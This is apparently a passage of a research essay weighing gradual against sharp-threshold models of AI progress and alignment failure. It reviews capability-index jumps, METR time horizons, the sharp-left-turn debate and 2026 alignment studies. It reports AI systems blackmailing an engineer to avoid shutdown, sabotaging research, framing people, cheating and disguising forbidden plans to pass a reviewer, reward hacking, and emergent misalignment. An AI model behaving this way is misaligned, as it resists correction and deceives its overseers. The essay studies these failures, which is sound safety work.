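A break in a capability curve can be a jump, where one new result lands far above the line of earlier results, or a change of slope, where the line gets steeper and stays steeper. A jump takes away some of the time people would have had to study the systems in between, but it does so only once, while a steeper slope shortens that time for every later system. Either would support the sharp-threshold model if it were large enough, but the breaks in AI so far are small. The best-documented break came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. The next few models improved at roughly the old rate.

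### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts (2015) measures jumps in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − value the old trend predicts for that date) / earlier progress per year

For an exponential trend, the values are logarithms. In 1919, for example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. At the previous rate of improvement, crossings would have taken another 351 years to reach that speed.

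*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 technological trends. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb, produced jumps of more than a century's progress at once that could not plausibly have been predicted from the earlier trend. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, starting from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). Even in this selection, only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of that kind.

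Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often described as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

The survey also gives Christiano some support. He had argued that technology improves smoothly on whatever people are trying to improve, while "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". AI Impacts sorted its trends in a similar way. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, and 11 of the 16 had a jump of over a century. Trends in measures closer to what a product is for averaged 0.3 jumps, and none of the six had a large one. The atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years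 in energy per unit of weight, but it did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, though, and Grace lists whether effort makes a trend smoother as an open question.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of British warships, the best record available, had been following a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will therefore find smaller jumps in the same data than someone who expects a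 straight line.

Jumps and sharp changes of slope tend to occur together. Of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as one of the changes. Of the 20 trends with at least one jump, 14 also had a sharp change of slope at the same time as a jump, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, so the models released after a jump are especially informative.

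### How the metric can create a jump

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* on which small language models scored no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. These findings looked like good evidence that capabilities jump as models grow.

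Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from strict scoring. Suppose a model must produce ten symbols in a row and gets no credit unless all ten are right. If it gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
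|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model's score can stay near zero and then rise sharply even while the model improves steadily on single symbols. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual.

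The underlying improvement was smoother than it looked, but the strict score is still valid if the task is all-or-nothing. A bank can't use a sum with nine of its ten digits right, and a burglar who fails at the last of ten steps doesn't get inside. The smoother curve accurately tracks the model's skill, while the strict one accurately tracks how useful that skill is for such tasks.

The most dramatic current case is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His post *Fable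 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

The apparent jump from under 1% to over 70% in eight months is compatible with steady improvement. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because a model that can do almost none of the tasks has to improve a lot before it can do many. If Astra's predecessors had started at exactly 1% and ability had risen by the same amount each month, the monthly scores would have been about 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 23, 38, 54 and 70%. The March and November scores alone can't show whether that happened. Astra's two results also differed by 30 points depending on how the testers connected the same model to the puzzles, which is another reason for caution.

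### Claude Mythos Preview

Composite indexes try to remove the S-curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In its usual form,

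expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A steady rise in C then produces an S-curve on each benchmark, at a different time for each. What remains on the index should be the underlying trend.

In April 2026 Anthropic published its own version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic looked only at those of its own models that had set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. It did this three times, with the break at a different recent model each time.

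The ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it was between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio means little, because the line after the break covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope after the break would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

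It makes more sense to treat the result as a jump and measure it in the way AI Impacts does. On Anthropic's graph Opus 4.6 appears to score about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of 8 points:

8 / 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years, or about 6 months of earlier progress

6 months − 2 months that had passed ≈ 4 months ahead of trend

Those scores are estimated by eye and don't quite fit Anthropic's own slope. At 67.4 points a year, scores would rise 11 points in two months, which would put the model between six and seven months ahead. The system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, gives the distance directly. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, which put it 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead. Anthropic later published an error range of roughly 156 to 163 for Mythos Preview's score, so the jump could have been anywhere from three to nine months.

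This jump falls far short of AI Impacts' standard of ten years' progress, which would be 136 points on the index. But ten years is too long a standard for a trend that began in 2024, in a field where a laboratory may release several models in half a year. For this dispute, the jump should be compared with the time people need to find and fix a model's faults. A five-month jump is long enough to skip one or two generations of models that researchers could otherwise have studied.

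Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found that the size of the bend varied a lot. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Its greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which left few to determine its score precisely. The index is therefore least reliable for the newest and strongest model, which is a weakness in a test for breaks.

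### Why Mythos Preview was above trend

If AI had caused the jump by speeding up AI research, the jump might have been the beginning of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concluded that it was not, mainly because the people who made the advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time hadn't helped much. Anthropic admits that it can't substantiate this publicly, since the details would help competitors, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

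Anthropic also pointed out that a jump in Mythos Preview's capabilities could reflect AI help only from earlier models, so its own contribution to research would appear later. Staff reported getting about four times as much done with it as with no AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

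Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, offered a simpler explanation, that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was bigger. If so, the jump resembles the *Great Eastern*, which was so far ahead largely because somebody paid for a much larger ship. A gradualist can accept such jumps fairly easily, since capability per dollar may have been improving smoothly all along. This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, because a research advance may have made a larger model worth training.

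### The models that followed

The historical survey suggests that a jump often comes with a new slope, so the best test of the break was what happened next. Anthropic's later system cards give these figures:

| Model | Release in 2026 | AECI score | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.3 to 158.9 | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | 1 point above, within the margin of error |
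| Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | Above by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | Above, level with Mythos 5 |

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the old trend. This is weak evidence about whether progress had sped up, because Mythos Preview had barely any time to help build Opus 4.7, and Anthropic treated both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as behind its frontier.

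Mythos 5 is the better test. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic argues that if the jump had been the start of gains that fed into the next models, Mythos 5 should have pulled further away from the old trend. Instead, the old trend appeared to continue, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". The published scores are consistent with this, as Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, or about 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old slope. The error ranges are several points wide, so the close match is partly luck, but the scores are hard to reconcile with a slope of 67 points a year. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, also found its results consistent with a model roughly on trend. In July, Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration in Opus 5 either.

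The Opus models alone would have shown nothing unusual in April and a jump in July. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old line, and Opus 5 scored 6.6 points more than Opus 4.8 about two months later. The 6.6 points are approximate because Anthropic recalculates the index for each report and used different benchmarks for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Where a break appears depends on which models people include, as well as on which tests they use.

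### From index points to working attacks

The jump was much larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well an AI can turn a weakness in software into a working attack, and called Mythos Preview a major advance at this. Anthropic found the same in a test using the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had built a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could do it very reliably, and it used four separate bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

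Yet on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the score rose only from 0.67 to 0.83. The two models were also just a few months apart on a general index, but one could rarely build a working attack on Firefox and the other usually could. An attack works only if several steps all succeed, as in the table of ten symbols.

This is an example of what Yudkowsky warns about, a modest gain in ability with an abrupt effect. It also supports the gradualists, because Anthropic discovered the ability in its own tests and limited access to the model before release. However, Mythos Preview had no apparent reason to hide its skill, so the episode doesn't show that testers would find an ability that an AI was hiding.

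### The change in time horizons

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for the longest tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures it mostly on software tasks, and originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that after METR updated its tasks in early 2026, the doubling time for models since 2024 was about three and a half months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, instead of a little over threefold. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

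This is a change of slope rather than a jump, and over time it had the larger effect. Two years at the faster rate gives nearly seven doublings instead of three and a half, which makes models' horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend. Those models end up two years ahead, compared with five months for Mythos Preview, though no single model stood out.

The post attributes the extra speed to scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Scaling up was easy while reinforcement learning used little of the available computing power, and the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as it used more. Progress does not seem to have slowed by October 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated that month that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025.

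METR's tasks are a limited test for breaks. They are mostly about programming, which AI companies work especially hard to improve, so results on them probably overstate progress elsewhere. Readers of the post also noticed that the 80% and 50% horizons, which used to grow together, had diverged, with the 80% horizon returning to roughly its earlier slope after a burst of faster growth. Some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures. The biggest problem is that METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. A large jump could now look like a small one, because a test that a model nearly completes can't measure how much more the model could have done.

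The faster doubling does little to favour either model of risk over the other, because Christiano and Yudkowsky can each reasonably say it fits what he expected. Christiano had described slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration, and Yudkowsky had expected some trends to break upwards, though he did not know which.

### Why a smooth curve does not refute Yudkowsky

In his comments on *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: the technology in an AI, its ability to think, and its effect on the world. He argues that an AI with 95% of a later AI's technology need not have 95% of its ability or even 10% of its effect, just as chimpanzees have less than a tenth of the effect of people. AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI, but it still broke the trend in Go. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80%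 slower than their first successful one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about who has to justify their assumption. Yudkowsky argues that smoothness is a specific claim about how technology turns into ability and ability into effects, and he complains that Christiano treats it as the default. Christiano thinks competition to make AI useful justifies the default.

Transatlantic flight shows how both could be right. Aircraft speed and range both improved year by year. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, and if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years' worth of progress ahead of the liners. But no aircraft had the range to cross until aircraft were already far faster than ships. The record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped by centuries' worth of progress, although neither speed nor range had jumped.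 Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, and adds that somebody watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

A smooth capability index is weak evidence against abrupt effects. It is stronger evidence if people have identified the abilities an AI would need to have the effect and are tracking each one separately. The missing requirement for crossing an ocean was obvious, but nobody knows every ability an AI would need to defeat human control, or how good it would have to be at each. This ignorance makes Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument somewhat stronger, but it also prevents him from saying where the threshold is.

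### What neither side could absorb

On rough probabilities, the Mythos Preview episode should move a neutral reader very little. Suppose the probability that some leading company would see a jump of about five months by now was 60% under the sharp-threshold model and 50% under the gradualist model. Christiano's view permits modest jumps, so a lower figure would be unfair to him. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, or 0.26 bits for the sharp threshold. Suppose also that the probability of a return to the old slope after such a jump was 70% under the gradualist model and 60% under the sharp-threshold model, since some sharp-threshold proponents expect AI's gains to compound. That return provides 0.22 bits for gradualism. The net result is 0.04 bits for the sharp threshold, which is too small to matter, and somewhat different figures will still give a result close to zero.

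A gradualist would have much more trouble explaining a single release that raised a broad index by two or more years' progress. On Anthropic's index, two years' progress would be about 27 points, nearly five times the Mythos Preview jump. Anthropic released seven models that appear in its trend analysis between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026, so a two-year jump would skip most of the intermediate systems that gradualists expect to learn from. Christiano could attribute a jump to neglect of the field, as he did with theorem proving before the Olympiad bet, or to a sudden increase in spending. He could not easily explain a jump in general usefulness at a company that was already spending heavily on it, if costs had not risen to match.

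A curve that would contradict Yudkowsky's view is harder to find, because his view is compatible with both steady progress up to human ability and a steep but smooth rise beyond it. His analogy with chimpanzees would be weaker if AIs passed the best human researchers and kept improving for several generations while their effects grew in proportion. For example, the share of research projects they finished unaided might rise from a tenth to a half to nearly all, and their success at getting past security in realistic tests might rise just as gradually. Intermediate minds would then have had intermediate effects, which he says did not happen in human evolution. His argument about incentives would still hold, because an AI waiting until it could be sure of winning would produce the same curves.

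## Do alignment methods fail as models become more capable?

Some alignment methods have failed when models gained new abilities, but the failures were partial, and developers noticed them and found better methods. In the clearest case, safety training that had been good enough for chatbots did not fully carry over when Anthropic's models began to work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In controlled tests, other methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Sharp-threshold proponents can accept these results, because the failure they fear would come at a level of capability that no experiment has reached.

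### The argument for a sharp left turn

The argument that alignment will fail suddenly comes from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It has four premises:

- At some point an AI starts to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without specific training, much as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering.
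- Many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capable systems tend to converge on general ability.
- What the AI uses this ability for is a "free parameter". Nothing pulls its goals towards its developers' goals with comparable force.
- An AI with almost any goal has reasons to stay in operation and avoid correction. As its reasoning improves, these reasons override the habits that developers trained into it.

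Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions, to let operators remove them from a game and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because avoiding that mistake is part of thinking well. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown would stop it from achieving anything.

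Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal. He adds that the AI would not have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans outdid the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

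Researchers can already test part of the claim about a free parameter. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on different documents about their intended values, and could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. So good examples alone do not determine a model's values, as Soares would expect. But the documents had a predictable effect, which gives developers another way to influence the result.

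### What Soares said would count as evidence

Soares expected people to object that nobody could test his theory. He answered by naming in advance some results he would not count against it, such as language models answering moral questions just as well as other questions. He also predicted that AIs would improve on measures of alignment before the turn, creating "a false sense of security".

Soares deserves credit for predicting that scores would improve, but gradualists expect this too, so an improvement is almost no evidence either way. He conceded that his model had an "inconvenient property", namely that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because everybody has already seen most of the early evidence he expects.

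He named two things that could change his mind, a technical understanding of intelligence and seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He could not specify the thresholds but hoped he would recognise them. In 2026 AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which might have seemed a reasonable threshold in 2022. Because he had not committed to a threshold, it is hard to say whether this should count against his view.

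### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human evolution had an unusual flaw that AI development does not share. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning dies with them. Only slight changes in their genes reach the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, they began to keep some of the learning that had previously been lost. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

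AI companies have no such reserve, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope concludes that the human takeoff is no reason to expect a similar one in AI. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly by doing AI research or refining its own training data, but he expects either process to allow experiments.

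He also rejects the lesson about condoms. Modern brains learn in modern surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of the same learning system. Comparing them does not show what one trained system does when its surroundings change. This is a good objection for models that stop learning after release. It would be weaker for AIs that keep learning as they work, because their developers would not choose most of what they learn from.

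Pope then lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will make any of the techniques useless. He expects some of the 88 pairs to need ordinary engineering to work together. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, since a new design could require new methods. To test the prediction, he suggests picking a pair at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

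This proposal is easier to carry out than most from either side. Its weakness is its choice of advances, which include better-tuned training settings and number formats that need less compute. Soares would have no reason to expect such changes to affect a model's goals. A harder test would include tool use, lasting memory and large amounts of reinforcement learning.

### Which generalises further?

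Some gradualists go further than Pope and think that alignment should generalise better than capability. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. AI training seems to follow the same pattern, since the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, is often a small addition to a much larger network. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss them constantly. Finally, an AI can assume that an outcome is bad if it is unsure, but it has no similarly simple rule for when it doesn't know how to achieve something.

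Millidge allows that a powerful AI could find flaws in a weaker reward model if it trained directly against that model. The main problem, however, is that understanding values differs from being motivated by them. Soares accepts that AIs will understand human morality, but he points out that humans understand reproduction and still use condoms.

An AI can remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a game in which an AI is trained to reach a coin that is always on the right of the screen. The AI may learn to go right instead of to get the coin, since both goals earn the same reward. If the coin is moved to the left, the AI still plays competently but goes the wrong way. Developers can prevent this by varying the coin's position in training, but only if they anticipate the problem.

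*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more recent argument for the pessimistic side, that small flaws in capability tend to correct themselves while small flaws in alignment do not. Suppose faulty training data has taught an AI that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2. The AI will get wrong answers and its code will fail, so it can track down the mistake. Now suppose faulty data has taught it to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but it won't see any failed calculation that shows the desire is a mistake. It will use the values it already has to decide whether to keep the desire.

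This argument seems right, but it shows only that developers have to supply the correction, not that they will fail to. An AI that wants its developers to correct its values would help them do it. According to the argument, though, somebody first has to train that wish into the AI cleanly enough.

### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the two sides are picturing different kinds of AI. Optimists picture one that works under close human supervision. People can have firm opinions about things they don't know how to do, such as making a super-plague, so an AI that learns their preferences can apply them even when it can do things they can't, and it can ask when it is unsure. Pessimists picture an AI that makes discoveries on its own for a long time, as human civilisation has.

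Open-ended discovery of this kind consists of producing new ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Byrnes thinks Pope considers only how ideas spread and neglects how they are produced and selected. Humans have roughly the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them new training data. This progress created choices that none of their ancestors had faced.

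Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev gives humans sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, and tests them in prehistoric Africa. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. Ev designed the drives on purpose, so Pope's complaint about evolution doesn't apply to her, but the results still surprise her. AI developers would have advantages Ev lacked, including the ability to watch and intervene, but Byrnes doubts they could keep up with an AI that was constantly producing new ideas.

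His account also makes the turn less sharp, because he expects the change to autonomous learning to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he fears that people will waste the time. In a discussion under the post, he told a more optimistic reader that today's language models cannot settle the question because the change has not happened yet. If he is right, the most useful measurements are how long AIs can make discoveries without human help and whether their behaviour changes as that time increases.

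### Three possible patterns

Suppose that researchers apply one alignment method, without changing it, to more and more capable models. The two models of risk allow three main patterns:

| Pattern | Who expects it | What testers see before any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The method keeps working or works better | Optimistic gradualists | Low failure rates |
| The method gradually gets worse | Gradualists who expect to replace methods in time | Rising failure rates |
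| The method works, then suddenly fails | Sharp-threshold proponents | Low failure rates |

Gradual worsening would be the most informative result to see early, because it would show that alignment methods become less effective as models become more capable and that people get a warning. The other two patterns look the same until the threshold. As in the coin game, two AIs with different goals can behave identically in every situation tested.

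A run of successes can still provide evidence if the sharp-threshold proponent says when to expect the failure. Suppose she gives the failure a 10% chance of occurring with each new generation of models, while the gradualist rules it out. Each generation without the failure then favours gradualism by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, or about 0.15 bits. Five such generations provide about 0.76 bits. If she thinks the failure cannot happen until AIs are far more capable than today's, the same five generations provide no evidence.

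Sudden failures at harmless levels of capability would be more useful evidence. If alignment methods often failed suddenly when models gained an important new ability, a sudden failure at a dangerous level would be more likely. If the methods usually lost only part of their effect, proponents of the sharp-threshold model would need to explain why dangerous levels would be different.

### The experiment that would help

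A good experiment would give the same alignment training to a series of models with the same design but increasing capability. It would then test them in situations unlike any in that training and plot the rate of misbehaviour against capability. A second version would align a model, make it much more capable through further training, and check whether it was still aligned. This version is closer to Soares's account, in which the capabilities of an already aligned system increase sharply.

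The tests would have to account for weaker models being unable to misbehave in some ways. A model can't blackmail an engineer if it doesn't understand the email that reveals his affair. Misbehaviour could therefore rise with capability even if models' inclinations stay the same.

AI companies compare the alignment of each new model with that of earlier ones, but they change the alignment training at the same time as the capabilities, and often change the tests too. When they find a failure, they train the next model to avoid it. A falling failure rate then shows that the company's efforts are keeping up, which matters to gradualists, but it doesn't show how the old method would have worked on the new model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The scores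 could have stayed the same because the underlying problem became harder while the methods improved, or because neither changed.

### Methods tested on larger models

An August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, comes fairly close to the first version of the experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, testing them on small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and building on whatever scored best. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

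The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the user wanted. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen. But when the agents worked with only one test, the resulting method did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues then applied the selected methods to larger models, and the improvements carried over in all ten cases. In six cases, the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one. The largest increase was 4.7 times, for power seeking, where the larger model came from a different family. For deception, the increase was 4.5 times, and both models came from Google's Gemma family. Four of the ten cases changed the model family as well as the size, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

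This is good evidence that a method need not fail as soon as a model gets bigger. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none was close to the general ability that Soares has in mind, so he would probably have expected the method to transfer too. If a gradualist gave this result a 90% probability and a sharp-threshold proponent gave it 80%, the result would provide about 0.17 bits of evidence for gradualism. The study also retrained each larger model with the method, and did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

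The study also tried using one AI to align a more capable one, which gradualists hope will work. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours, the best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and two index points is a small difference in capability.

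The agents' work partly resembles the process that worries Byrnes, since they produced ideas, selected the best and built on them with little human direction. The selection relied on ready-made tests in a narrow field, so it falls well short of the open-ended discovery he describes. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

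### When Claude became an agent

The clearest example of an alignment method falling behind a new ability comes from Anthropic. In tests published in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used the models for chatting, but when the models acted as agents, they tended to fall back on what they had learned from their original training text.

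Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged temptations involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
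| A larger set of such examples | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action had little effect, even in situations very similar to the test, but explaining the reasons worked much better. The advice on users' dilemmas was the most impressive remedy because it used about 1/28 as much text as the larger set and looked quite different from the test. It also produced better results on a separate, broader assessment.

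By contrast, training on imitations of the test could lower the test score without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The two models would have seemed equally safe on their blackmail scores alone.

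This episode gives some support to both the sharp-threshold and gradualist models. The AIs became able to act as agents and their alignment did not fully carry over, which Soares predicts will happen on a larger scale. But testers found the failure while it was harmless, worked out the cause and largely fixed it by the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The failure was also partial, since Sonnet 4 behaved well in most of the tests. On balance this looks more like the gradualist model, though the AI was too weak to do serious harm or to prevent the fix.

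Kutasov and colleagues also ran a modest version of the second experiment. They gave some copies of a small Claude model better alignment training and then put all the copies through reinforcement learning. The better-trained copies kept their advantage. However, this reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models less harmful, so reinforcement learning on difficult programming tasks would have been a tougher test. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and that methods that work now might become less effective as models improve.

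### How far good and bad behaviour spread

Other experiments keep capability roughly constant and measure how widely a small amount of training changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. According to ICLR Blogposts, the model then began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, although the training involved only code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

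The result is alarming because a narrow change undid much of the model's earlier alignment. It also suggests that models learn good and bad behaviour as parts of a general character. Researchers later found internal features corresponding to a "misaligned persona", and could cause or suppress the bad behaviour by adjusting them. If character is general, good behaviour should also spread from one area to others.

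OpenAI researchers tested that idea in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 alignment tests unrelated to the conversations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

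In a stricter version, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on programming tasks. This makes it hard to argue that alignment training improves behavior only in the situations it covers. But the two models were about equally capable, so the study measures how alignment spreads to new situations and provides little evidence about whether it would hold after a large gain in capability.

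Another result from Jagadeesh and colleagues fits Soares's view better. If alignment were a single strong tendency, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on the others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is slightly more than chance would produce. The newer models scored better on the desired traits overall, but willingness to accept correction, the trait Soares most expects to fail, remained one of their weaker points.

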